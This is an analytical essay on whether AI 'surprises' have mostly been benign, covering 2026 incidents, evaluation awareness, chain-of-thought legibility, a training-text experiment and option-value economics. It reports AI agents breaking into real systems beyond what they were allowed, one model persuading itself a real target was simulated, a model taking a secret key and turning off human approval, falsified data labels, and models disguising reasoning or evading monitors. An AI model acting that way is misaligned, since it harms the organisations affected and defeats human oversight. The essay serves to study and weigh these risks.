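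- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to go further in. It had reasoned early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that this was a simulation, partly because the machines gave the year as 2026.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then worked out that the company was real, and stopped.

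By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The newest model behaved best, which fits Leike's trend, but Anthropic warns that three isolated incidents aren't a controlled comparison.

The search had missed a fourth break-in, by an early version of Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff found it in August in a further set of transcripts. It dated from January 2026, the month of Leike's optimistic post. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, reviewed 9.2 million more closely, and found no other case as severe.

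More cases became public in the autumn. An OpenAI agent got past the controls on Australia's Medicare statistics portal and read non-public files, though The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reports no sign of patient records among them. On 15 October India's computer security agency announced that several AI companies had told it about similar incidents in India. Aryan's *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent* reports that the agents read business records containing personal data, and that none of the organisations had detected them. iAfrica's *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data* notes that this was worse than the Australian case in one respect, since the agent in Australia apparently didn't reach anyone's medical records. However, the agents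 in India seem to have used access that organisations had left open, without the more elaborate hacking at Hugging Face.

### Whether the operators were at fault

Many people read these incidents as human mistakes. Anthropic calls its own "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around a model that lets it act). The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* agrees that no model decided to break out. Claude had been assigned to attack and had false information about where it was. Some readers of Cotra's post asked why OpenAI hadn't simply cut off internet access. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasizes OpenAI's monitoring and governance.

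For Anthropic's break-ins, this is mostly right. A correct network setting would have prevented all of them, and Anthropic thinks telling the models in the prompt which systems were off limits would probably have been enough. The models showed no goal of their own. But the setting can't explain why one model stopped when it realised its target was real and another didn't. Anthropic says Mythos 5 fell short of ideal behaviour whatever it believed about its surroundings.

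The explanation fits OpenAI's case less well, because its agents broke through the barriers, found one another and kept going after recognising that the attack was out of bounds. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the safeguards on the company's public products would have detected the attack. That is reassuring about those products, but the company had chosen to run the tests without those safeguards.

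The break-ins at other companies were surprising even if the operators were to blame. Engineers often misconfigure tests, and with most software the test just fails. Here the same kind of mistake led to break-ins because the software could look for another way to complete its task. Operators can't guard against that without some idea of what the system will do when something goes wrong, which these operators didn't have.

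After the Hugging Face incident, METR called for independent investigations into whether the behaviour involved emerged unexpectedly, which training runs reinforced it, and whether the planned remedies would work (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*). METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months.

### Why nobody can count the surprises

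Optimists say that most surprises have been good, but nobody has a complete list of surprises to check this against. The table contains only well-known examples, so it can't be used to estimate what share of all surprises were good.

The closest thing to a list of past surprises is a monitor of AI incidents and hazards run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Its entries include OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). No comparable register exists for models that turned out unexpectedly well-behaved. The monitor doesn't record whether anyone was surprised, so it mixes failures that engineers expected with ones they didn't.

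Researchers search much harder for bad surprises than for good ones. Anthropic went through 481 million transcripts for signs of trouble, and nobody has done the same for unexpected honesty. This makes the published record look worse than the truth. But outside the laboratories, people miss bad surprises, which makes the record look better than the truth. None of the Indian organisations noticed the intrusions, and they learned of them only because AI companies chose to disclose them. No one has measured either bias.

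People also stop thinking of good surprises as surprises once they are familiar. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* describes a test on which models did little better than guessing in 2023. By the start of 2025 they matched human experts, and by the end of the year the best scored 90% or more. The speaker presents this as one of many progress graphs the audience will have already seen. Yet experts have repeatedly underestimated scores like these, so strictly speaking, many of them were surprises. Including them would make the optimists' list much longer. It would also add better scores at breaking into computers, which are good or bad depending on who is using the model.

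The safety gains of 2025 are hard to classify for a different reason: people worked for them. Bad behaviour alarmed Leike, his colleagues trained against it, and the training worked better than he had expected. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Greenblatt's view that the risk is "very elastic to how much people try". The training's success was a good surprise, but it depended on people taking the bad surprises seriously.

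Even with complete records, the number of surprises would depend on how people divided up events. Anthropic's first three break-ins came from six test runs and one wrong setting, so they could be six surprises, three or one. The July attack could be one surprise, the five that Cotra lists, or 700. Six runs out of 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, so misbehaviour seems extremely rare when counted by run. It seems common when counted by model, because three different Claude models broke into real companies in those runs.

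Events can also be hard to classify. In 2016 the boat that wouldn't finish its race was a harmless joke, but OpenAI now presents it as an early example of the behaviour that drove the attack on Hugging Face. In an attack reported in December, the AI search company Perplexity blocked an autonomous agent that was looking for its cloud credentials. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) says related attacks obtained credentials at two other companies. If a criminal directed the agent at those targets, it did what its operator wanted and doesn't count as a surprise. If it had strayed from a test, it would belong with the July attack.

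The size of each surprise's benefit or harm matters more than the number of surprises. Suppose that 99 surprises are each worth $1 million and the hundredth costs $200 million. Then 99% of them are good, but people are still $101 million worse off. So far, weighing surprises by size probably helps the optimists, because the good ones have been very valuable. Companies have built an industry on models that generalise well and learn from a prompt, while the victims of the July attack lost some private data and had to do a lot of repair work.

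That comparison counts only the damage that agents did, not what each event revealed about the system that caused it. Most of the disagreement about the July attack is over how much it revealed. Cotra thinks the agents could easily have hidden from human investigators if they had been trying to fool people instead of a scorer. She puts the attack more than halfway from the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. This is her personal view, and many of her readers thought that better isolation would have solved the problem.

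## What a mostly harmless record shows about the next surprise

None of the surprises described so far was a catastrophe, meaning an event that kills large numbers of people or does damage on a similar scale. Optimists can fairly ask why the next one should be different. If the next surprise resembles the earlier ones, simple arithmetic shows how much evidence of safety a record without catastrophes provides by itself.

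### Sixty surprises and no catastrophe

Suppose the record contains 60 surprises, a number invented for the example. Let *p* be the chance that any one surprise turns out to be a catastrophe, and assume that it is the same each time and that one surprise doesn't affect another. The chance of getting through all 60 without a catastrophe is then (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. If *p* were 10%, that chance would be only 0.2%, so we can more or less rule out 10%. Statisticians usually draw the line where the observed record would have had a 5% chance:

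*(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05*

Taking logarithms gives 60 × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05). For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3. So 60*p* ≈ 3, and *p* is about 5%. In general, after *n* trials without an event, the 95% upper confidence limit on its chance is 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three.

The rule of three gives an upper limit on *p*, the chance that a surprise is a catastrophe. For a best guess, people often use Laplace's rule, which assumes that before the first surprise every value of *p* from 0 to 1 was equally likely. One way to derive the estimate is to draw a random number between 0 and 1 for *p* and another for each surprise, and to count a surprise as a catastrophe if its number is below *p*. If none of 60 surprises was a catastrophe, *p* is the lowest of the 61 numbers. They divide the range into 62 gaps, and the next surprise's number is equally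 likely to land in any of them. Only the lowest gap is below *p*, so the next surprise has a 1/62 chance of being a catastrophe, or about 1.6%.

The same picture gives the chance of a catastrophe in the next 20 surprises. The number *p* has a 1 in 61 chance of being the lowest of 61 numbers and a 1 in 81 chance of being the lowest of 81. So after 60 surprises without a catastrophe, the chance that the next 20 also pass without one is (1/81) ÷ (1/61) = 61/81, or about 75%, which leaves about a 25% chance of at least one catastrophe.

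That 25% depends heavily on the starting assumption in Laplace's rule, which gives a 50% chance that the first surprise will be a catastrophe, a figure hardly anyone believes. Someone who started with a best guess of 1%, and held it as firmly as about 100 observations would justify, would now estimate a 0.6% chance that the next surprise will be a catastrophe and an 11% chance that at least one of the next 20 will be.

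A clean record fits a wide range of values:

| True chance per surprise | Chance of 60 without a catastrophe | Chance of at least one in the next 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 94% | 2% |
| 1% | 55% | 18% |
| 5% | 5% | 64% |

Suppose someone thinks 0.01% and 1% are equally likely. A clean record is 1.8 times as likely if the lower figure is right, so their confidence in that figure should rise only modestly, from 50% to 64%.

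Surprises are hard to count, but this has little effect on the forecast, which depends mostly on how long the coming period is compared with the record. If we split every surprise into ten smaller ones, the record would contain 600, and the rule of three would put the ceiling at 0.5%. But the next stretch of time would then bring 200 surprises instead of 20, so Laplace's rule would again give about 25% (200/801).

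Both rules assume that future surprises resemble past ones, so the order of the record doesn't matter. That is reasonable for a factory testing identical light bulbs, but less reasonable for AI, because companies replace their models every few months.

### The same fault in a stronger model

The same odd behaviour can do more damage when a model is more capable or has access to more systems. Score-chasing, for example, did more damage in the attack on Hugging Face than in the boat race.

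OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the most capable model the company had widely released, gives examples of both kinds of growth. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cyber capability. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also tested Astra on simulated versions of its own employees' coding tasks, where the model's main fault was overeagerness. While investigating duplicate notifications, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another task, it set up an hourly helper with every available permission and turned off human approval of each action.

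There were only 34 serious faults like these in 54,218 tasks. But the damage from taking a key without permission depends almost entirely on what the key gives access to.

The risk of catastrophe can rise while the record stays clean. Suppose six generations of models have produced ten surprises each, and the chance that a surprise would be catastrophic started at 0.01% and doubled with each generation. The chance of a clean record would be 94%. If the doubling continued, the next two generations would bring 20 more surprises and an 18% chance of at least one catastrophe. If the chance were instead a constant 0.1% per surprise, the next 20 surprises would carry a risk of only 2%. A clean record would also have a 94% chance in that case, so nobody could tell the two cases apart by looking at the record.

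Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the real situation is closer to my example with the doubling. He argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that risk keeps rising by default until something happens, and that the absence of a big disaster offsets this only modestly. He quotes Anthropic's own assessment that the alignment risk from its models is still "very low" but higher than it was before Claude Mythos Preview. The doubling is an assumption, though, and defences improve too.

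### Inferring safety from each safe step

Scott Alexander's essay *Against the Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024) also carried, replies to optimists, who often say that people have warned about every new generation of models and been wrong each time. He imagines a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The patient takes 100 mg, then 250 mg, then 500 mg. Before each dose the doctor warns that it might not be safe, and each time the patient is fine. The patient concludes that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

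Alexander argues that "maybe this thing that will happen eventually will happen now" isn't proved wrong each time nothing happens. He applies this to AI in a passage that readers discuss on Astral Codex Ten, writing that some people mock those who worried about models trained with 10²³ arithmetic operations, then 10²⁴, and now worry about 10²⁵.

He is right about the logic, but the drug example makes the case look stronger than it is. Almost anything is poisonous at some dose, so we know from the start that the doctor will eventually be right. But people disagree about whether AI will become catastrophic at some scale. One reader raised this objection, and another asked how many safe doses the patient would have to take before the doctor should admit that the drug is harmless.

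A third reader answered with the example of someone who is 99% sure that an event will happen and thinks it equally likely on each of the next 1,000 days. One quiet day should barely lower their confidence, but 990 quiet days should lower it to about 50%, because the event must now happen in the last ten days or not at all. Meanwhile, the chance that it will happen the next day rises from 0.1% to 5%. The person should therefore become less sure that the event will happen, but more worried that it will happen the next day.

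So safe steps count against the doctor, but how much depends on how far the scale goes, and nobody knows that for AI. One participant noted that it isn't clear whether to measure the distance in time, computing power or training data. A warning about a specific point on the scale is easier to test. If someone says that models trained with 10²⁵ operations will probably cause a catastrophe and the models don't, that person was wrong. Readers asked which specific predictions of AI danger had failed in this way, and one who had assumed there were some couldn't name any. Another complained that claims about the greatest dangers never come with a date, so nobody can refute them.

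An optimist can also argue that each safe generation of models might lower the chance of catastrophe in the next. One commenter thinks that enough well-behaved models trained with 10²⁶ operations could stop a hostile one trained with 10²⁷, if they had practised on weaker opponents. The reply was that rival companies and countries would own those models and might be using them against each other.

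Doctors judge a drug by examining the patient as well as by counting the doses the patient has survived. A reader made a similar point about Alexander's example of Fidel Castro's age. If a trustworthy examination shows that an old man has no cancer, he is unlikely to die of cancer next month, whatever the average risk at his age. AI developers also examine their models, and if those examinations work, they are far more useful than a count of past surprises.

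### Models that recognise tests

Tests are less informative if a model behaves well because it recognises them. Researchers look for this "evaluation awareness" in a model's written reasoning and in its internal activity. They also show models transcripts and ask which came from tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) found that leading models can tell tests from real use with accuracy well above chance.

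Apollo Research, an outside organisation that looks for deception in AI models, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. At a very high effort setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At maximum effort, it did so in 50.6%. Astra behaved much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. But given Astra's awareness of being tested and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

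According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Anthropic also found internal signs of test recognition on about 26% of the problems in a standard programming test, but in under 1% of real conversations. Anthropic says Claude Sonnet 5 is significantly more likely than earlier models to mention that it is being tested. In its report on Mythos 5, Anthropic says the model often recognises tests but doesn't always mention it.

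Suppose a model misbehaves only when it hasn't recognised a test, and it recognises half of its tests. Testers then see half the true rate of misbehaviour, so they can roughly correct for this by doubling what they see. If the model recognises 99% of its tests, they see a hundredth of the true rate. An awareness rate of 50.6% is therefore not very alarming if the model always mentions its awareness. If it sometimes doesn't, testers don't know how large a correction to make.

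*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes one way to detect unspoken awareness of being tested. The researchers use a model with a signal that real models lack: it adds type hints, a kind of label, to its code when it detects a test. If the hints appear but the written reasoning doesn't mention a test, the model has detected one without mentioning it.

It isn't clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares studies that disagree. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that voiced awareness of being tested had little effect on the answers of downloadable reasoning models, while Aranguri and Bloom found that it made one such model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic suppressed voiced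 awareness inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model became more likely to misbehave in some of the tests that tempted it to. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that awareness wasn't distorting the results much at that point. He expects later models to recognise tests more often and mention it less.

The best evidence for the optimist comes from OpenAI's simulated coding tasks. Astra received 53% fewer serious flags than Sol, but it also mentioned more often that it was being tested (in 9.6% of tasks, against 2.8% for Sol). If that awareness explained the improvement, the gap should have shrunk when OpenAI left out the tasks where either model mentioned a test, but Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags. This rules out voiced awareness as the explanation, but Astra may also have recognized tests without mentioning it.

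A model that recognises a test can also look more dangerous than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulated security exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out using the internet. It often suspected that it was in a simulation, and sometimes correctly identified the simulation's flaws. If Astra attacks only when it rightly believes that nothing is real, the test exaggerates the danger. The institute is still investigating whether that is the case, but Anthropic's Mythos 5 has already reasoned its way into believing that a real target was simulated.

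Some of this awareness comes from training. In one study described in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, researchers extended only the training stage that rewards checkable answers, and the model mentioned tests about twice as often. Apollo and OpenAI had earlier trained models not to scheme. *The Evaluation Differential* reports that those models then took fewer secret actions but also became more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may have come from recognizing the tests.

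### Reasoning that is harder to read

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, in what developers call a chain of thought. People can read it to discover behaviour that no test was designed to find. A critic quoted in Fortune (2026) pointed out that reading the chain of thought was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened in the Hugging Face attack.

Reading a model's reasoning helps only if the model writes down what matters and can't easily disguise it. In March 2026, Bishop (2026) reported encouraging evidence on disguise in *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking*. OpenAI had told 13 models to change how they wrote their reasoning, for example by avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters, and the models mostly failed.

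Six months later, OpenAI reported that Astra had followed such instructions in 60.9% of chains of about 1,000 tokens (pieces of words), compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. In one case, OpenAI asked Astra a trivia question and told it to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk, then gave the right answer. Anyone who had inferred in March from 13 failures that the next model would also fail would have been wrong by September.

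OpenAI doesn't know why this happened. It is fairly confident that training didn't put significant direct pressure on how the reasoning looked, and quite confident that changes to the model's design weren't responsible. Some experts told Fortune that the new design alarmed them anyway, because other companies might copy it.

Astra also writes less than Sol and leaves out more of the evidence a monitor needs. When OpenAI told it to carry out secret sabotage in a copy of the company's own systems, it sometimes avoided triggering the alarm that would page the security team. But a stricter monitor that could see both its actions and its reasoning caught almost every attempt. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text. Apparently, it could disguise its thinking about the trivia question only because the question required so little reasoning. Most of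 these results come from tests where OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so they don't show that it would try to do so unprompted.

If the next generations get worse at a similar rate, OpenAI expects that it will soon be much less confident in its ability to detect many kinds of misbehaviour. A year with few reported surprises could then mean that surprises had become rarer or only that fewer people had noticed them.

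### Causes that could keep surprises benign

Optimists can make a stronger argument by explaining why most surprises have been benign than by counting them. If the same cause will operate in the next model, we can expect good behaviour from it too, even if it is more capable. Engineers similarly trust a new bridge because of what they know about steel, even if few similar bridges have been built.

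One such cause is the training text. A model that learns to predict human writing picks up human concepts and habits, so it will probably respond to new situations in ways that people would recognise and often approve of. That may be why models trained mostly on English instructions also followed instructions in other languages.

The training method tends to make small changes to what a model has already learned, so later training is more likely to strengthen a familiar pattern than to create an alien goal from nothing.

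Gradual release is another reason the record is mostly harmless. Companies release models that are each somewhat more capable than the last, and users and testers find faults while the damage is still small. Developers then fix these faults before a stronger model arrives.

The strongest evidence for this comes from an experiment OpenAI ran after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI took some of the hardest tasks from the same security test and planted a second copy of the answer in nearby systems that the model had no permission to attack. Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked those systems in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI says it didn't train Astra on imitations of this test, though it did penalise cheating in other tasks. In another test, built after Astra's training had finished, Sol tried to get round a warning or access barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. So the repair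 seems to have carried over to unfamiliar situations. Anthropic also had good news that summer, when its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties.

The UK institute's results suggest that a repair that eliminates a fault in the developer's own tests may leave a similar fault in place. The institute built its exercise around a type of attack that models had recently carried out on real software projects, and Astra still went after outside targets in 12% of runs. Gradual release works only if a fault appears in a small form first and somebody acts on it. OpenAI had small warnings from May 2026 onwards, and the attack still happened in July.

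Human-like behaviour isn't always safe either. People lie and steal, and they have written a great many stories in which machines rebel.

### An experiment on the training text

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested how much the text matters by training four versions of a 6.9-billion-weight model from scratch. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with most of the writing about AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

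The researchers then gave the models thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one aligned and one misaligned. For example, an AI that is designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly to its own. The documents covered situations like those in one set of questions, and the researchers kept a second set, based on textbooks, separate:

| Training text | Misaligned choices, matching questions | Misaligned choices, separate questions |
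|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

This is good evidence that training text shapes a model's default behaviour, as the optimist says. Good examples helped even on questions that no document covered. Much of the advantage survived fine-tuning. When the researchers told the fine-tuned models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

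The result for the ordinary model, trained on normal web text, is less encouraging. It did only slightly better than the 50% expected from random guessing, and what people had written about AI seems to have made it do worse. A model this small may also have misunderstood some of the questions. Human text can evidently push a model in either direction, depending on what it contains.

The good examples also failed to protect the model's good default from emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four versions on a small amount of bad medical, financial or sports advice, and every version began to misbehave more broadly. None of the four kinds of training text protected the model consistently better than the others. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, a version trained on good examples and then on risky financial advice recommended absolute censorship.

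Some of the study's results were surprising. After fine-tuning, the version trained with bad examples behaved better than the ordinary one. Adding good examples only at the very end of pre-training worked nearly as well as adding ten times as many throughout. The researchers say they have no clear explanation for such results, so even people who know that training text affects a model's behavior can't yet predict all its effects.

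The models were also small and had not been trained with reinforcement learning, and choosing between two options is much easier than behaving well throughout a long task. The experiment shows that one of the optimist's proposed causes exists, but not that it is strong enough to determine how the most capable models behave.

### Evidence that would favour each side

One more harmless surprise would move Laplace's estimate only from 1/62 to 1/63. Experiments on the causes could move it much further.

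The optimist's case would be considerably stronger if developers repeated the training-text experiment on a leading model and the good behaviour lasted through reinforcement learning. It would be stronger still if the model also resisted emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues mention earlier evidence that pre-training influences larger models more, which would help the optimist if it holds here. If reinforcement learning erased the effect, there would be little reason to expect human text to keep future models well behaved.

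Developers could also suppress test awareness inside each new model and measure its behaviour again. If misbehaviour stayed equally rare, their tests would deserve more trust than Apollo gave them. If it rose, and rose further with each generation, then some of the recent improvement would not be real. Anthropic's result with Sonnet 4.5 is slight evidence that some of it isn't, while OpenAI's comparison without the test-aware tasks is evidence that the improvement is real.

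Fixes are easiest to judge on tests that the developer hasn't seen. The optimist should expect a fault that disappears from OpenAI's tests to disappear from the UK institute's tests too. Astra's record is mixed so far. The institute found no unprompted sabotage of safety research, but it did find the attacks on outside targets.

How serious a fault is when first noticed also matters. Gradual release protects people if most faults appear as minor nuisances a model generation before they could do serious harm. A series of faults that developers discovered only after real damage, or only because a victim complained, would be evidence that gradual release doesn't provide this protection, even if none of the faults was catastrophic.

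## When uncertainty about harm is a reason to wait

Most of the evidence that would show whether the next surprise is likely to be benign doesn't exist yet. A developer with a new model can release it now or hold it back until there is more evidence. According to steps 3 and 4 of the argument for caution, holding back is wiser when some of the possible harm is irreversible. Economists have studied choices like this since the 1970s, and their results support the argument under conditions that AI doesn't always meet.

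### A system that may cause an irreversible loss

Suppose a system yields 100 in each of two periods, whether or not it is dangerous. There is a 10% chance that it is dangerous, in which case using it causes a single, irreversible loss of 1,500.

Deploying it now is worth 200 − 0.1 × 1,500 = 50 on average, so a developer choosing only between deploying now and never deploying would deploy now.

Suppose the developer waits one period and finds out for certain whether the system is dangerous. It gives up the first 100. In the second period it deploys the system if it is safe and scraps it if it is dangerous, which has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 = 90. Waiting is better by 40, even though deploying immediately was worthwhile and the example assumes no risk aversion.

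The whole advantage of waiting comes from what the developer learns. If it learns nothing, it faces the same 10% chance of danger in the second period, with only one period of yields left to offset it. Deploying then would be worth 100 − 150 = −50, so the developer wouldn't deploy at all. Waiting would therefore be worth 0, which is less than deploying now is worth.

Real tests are somewhere in between. Let *p* be the chance that the system is dangerous and *q* the chance that waiting reveals the danger if there is one. Let *b* be the yield per period and *L* the loss. Waiting always costs the first period's yield. If there is a danger and the wait reveals it, the developer also gives up the second period's yield but avoids the loss, which saves *L* − *b*. Waiting therefore beats deploying now when:

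*p × q × (L − b) > b*

With the numbers above, waiting is better than deploying only if it reveals at least 71% of dangers. Even if it reveals all of them, *p* must be above about 7% for waiting to be better. When *p* is 1%, deploying is worth 185 and waiting 99.

The formula is a problem for the argument from unpredictability because only the product of *p* and *q* matters. If nobody understands how trained models behave, that is a reason to take a higher *p* seriously, but it may also mean that another six months of testing would reveal little, which lowers *q*.

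The developer could also run a trial at one-tenth of full scale during the first period. Suppose the trial reveals whether the system is dangerous, and the developer scraps it if it is. If the loss shrinks in proportion to the scale, the trial is worth 10 − 15 + 90 = 85, nearly as much as waiting. This is the case for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, because with a tenth as many users it will harm roughly a tenth as many people. If even a small trial can cause the whole loss, as with a model that could escape from the trial and spread, the trial is worth 10 − 150 + 90 = −50.

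| What the developer does | Average value |
|---|---|
| Deploys now | 50 |
| Waits and learns the truth | 90 |
| Waits, with a 50% chance of finding any danger | 20 |
| Waits and learns nothing | 0 |
| Runs a small trial, and the loss shrinks with it | 85 |
| Runs a small trial, and the loss doesn't shrink | −50 |

Testing an AI system in a laboratory usually counts as waiting, but some tests are in effect small trials that carry their own risks. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

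### Option value

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described the advantage of waiting in 1974, as did Claude Henry in a separate paper. Fisher restates the problem in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997). A landowner can preserve or develop a piece of land in each of two periods. Development is irreversible, and the owner learns at the start of the second period what each choice would then be worth. Analysts had long replaced those uncertain future benefits with their average, and Fisher admits he had too.

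Option value is what this shortcut misses. If *D* is the second-period benefit of developing, *K* is the benefit of keeping the land as it is, and E stands for an average over what might turn out to be true, then:

*option value = E[max(D, K)] − max(E[D], E[K])*

Someone who learns first can pick the better choice in each case instead of the one that is better on average. In the example, deploying in the second period brings 100 if the system is safe and −1,400 if it isn't, and not deploying brings 0. A developer who learns whether the system is safe deploys only if it is, and gets 90 on average. For a developer who doesn't learn this, deploying brings −50 on average, so the better choice is not to deploy and get 0. The option value is the difference, 90. It can never be negative, because a developer can always ignore what they learn.

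A positive option value doesn't settle the decision. Here the developer has to subtract the 50 that deploying now would bring from the option value of 90, which leaves an advantage of 40 for waiting. Fisher argues that option value in this sense equals the value that investors place on being able to postpone an investment. The two differ in this example, because being able to postpone raises the best available result from 50 to 90 and so is worth only 40, not 90. Fisher's proof works when someone who ignored the chance to learn would have waited anyway. The OECD cites a later proof by Traeger that the two concepts are distinct but related.

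In the land problem, developing now affects the future mainly by removing a choice. Many other harms, such as those from asbestos or carbon dioxide, build up with use. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) asked whether people who consume something that may be toxic should consume less now if they expect to learn more about the danger later. They assumed that the damage depends on how much people have consumed in total.

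The answer depends on people's preferences, because learning has two opposite effects. Better information will help them choose well later, so they can worry less about the future and consume more now. But they may also learn something terrible, and that is a reason to hold back. For small risks, and for risks with only two possible outcomes, holding back wins only if their "prudence" is more than twice their risk aversion. Risk aversion measures how much they dislike a gamble, and prudence measures how strongly an uncertain future makes them save. If *v* is the utility they get from consumption:

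*risk aversion A = −v″ / v′, prudence P = −v‴ / v″, and the condition is P > 2A*

For the utility functions that economists use most, *A* = *γ*/*x* and *P* = (*γ* + 1)/*x*, where *x* is consumption and *γ* is a constant, so the condition reduces to *γ* < 1. Published estimates of *γ* run from 0.1 to 100, so they don't establish whether the condition holds. In a numerical example with *γ* = 0.5, better information cut early consumption from 10 to 4, and to less than 2 when people couldn't reduce what had already built up. With *γ* = 2 and no such limit, better information made them consume more.

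Economists still disagree about how often irreversibility favours caution. Gollier and Treich later wrote that the case for keeping options open under uncertainty has a "weak economic basis", because other effects also matter. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists generally recognise, but fails when people strongly prefer steady consumption over time.

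Publishing a model's weights is much like developing the land, because a company does it once and can't undo it. An economy's growing reliance on AI is more like the toxic good, so the chance to learn more is a less dependable reason to slow down.

### Slow adoption if time teaches

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, applied this reasoning to AI. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, the sectors using it suffer damage, and some can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes a future one less likely, so more sectors should switch over time.

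With the numbers they chose for illustration, the best plan is to adopt the new technology very slowly. They put the initial chance of a disaster at 20%, twice the existential risk that AI experts had estimated in a survey, to include lesser harms. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors using the new technology can't switch back to the old one, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption takes about 40 years. If no disaster has happened by then, the chance that one is coming has fallen to about 3%.

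*Regulating Transformative Technologies* finds that a technology with faster growth can call for slower adoption. Faster growth puts more of the benefits in the future, where a short delay hardly affects them, and makes a later disaster worse. If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years.

The two-period example can reproduce this result. If the second-period yield and the loss both triple, deploying now is worth −50 and waiting is worth 270. But if only the yield triples, the advantage of waiting falls to 20, from 40 in the original example. The result depends on damage being large and growing with capability. Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth speeds up adoption when damage is small compared with output.

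They also explain why companies might move too fast even if they calculate correctly. Suppose the developer in the example would bear only a third of the loss, or 500. Deploying now is then worth 150 to the developer and waiting is worth 90, so it deploys, although everyone together would be better off if it waited. A tax on using the technology could correct this, as could barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

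The slow path depends most on the assumption that people learn about the danger as time passes, and would learn just as fast if nobody used the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a simplification, and defend it by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They also acknowledge that early use might teach people more, or might increase the danger, and leave both possibilities for later work.

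### Fast adoption if use teaches

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) considers the possibility that early use teaches people more about AI's harms. In the paper's model, people discover a danger only by using AI, and the more they use it, the more likely they are to discover it.

Suppose a dangerous system does 750 in harm in each period of use, instead of 1,500 once, and the harm stops when the developer withdraws it. Deploying brings 100 − 75 = 25 in the first period and reveals whether the system is dangerous. The second period is then worth 90, for a total of 115, which is better than waiting, even if waiting would also have revealed the danger. With a 20% chance of danger, the first period is worth −50 but the second is worth 80, so deploying is still worthwhile.

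On these numbers it stays worthwhile until the chance of danger reaches about 24%. (The threshold printed in Gans's January 2024 draft would give 31%. It has a minus sign where his own expression for the payoff requires a plus.)

If people can't withdraw AI once they have adopted it, the result depends on what they expect. Gans calls them optimistic if they think AI will do more good than harm on average. Compared with a world where nobody could learn anything, learning changes first-period adoption like this:

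| How people learn | They can reverse adoption | They can't reverse adoption |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Faster | Slower if optimistic, faster or unchanged if pessimistic |
| In the laboratory | Unchanged | Slower if optimistic, unchanged if pessimistic |

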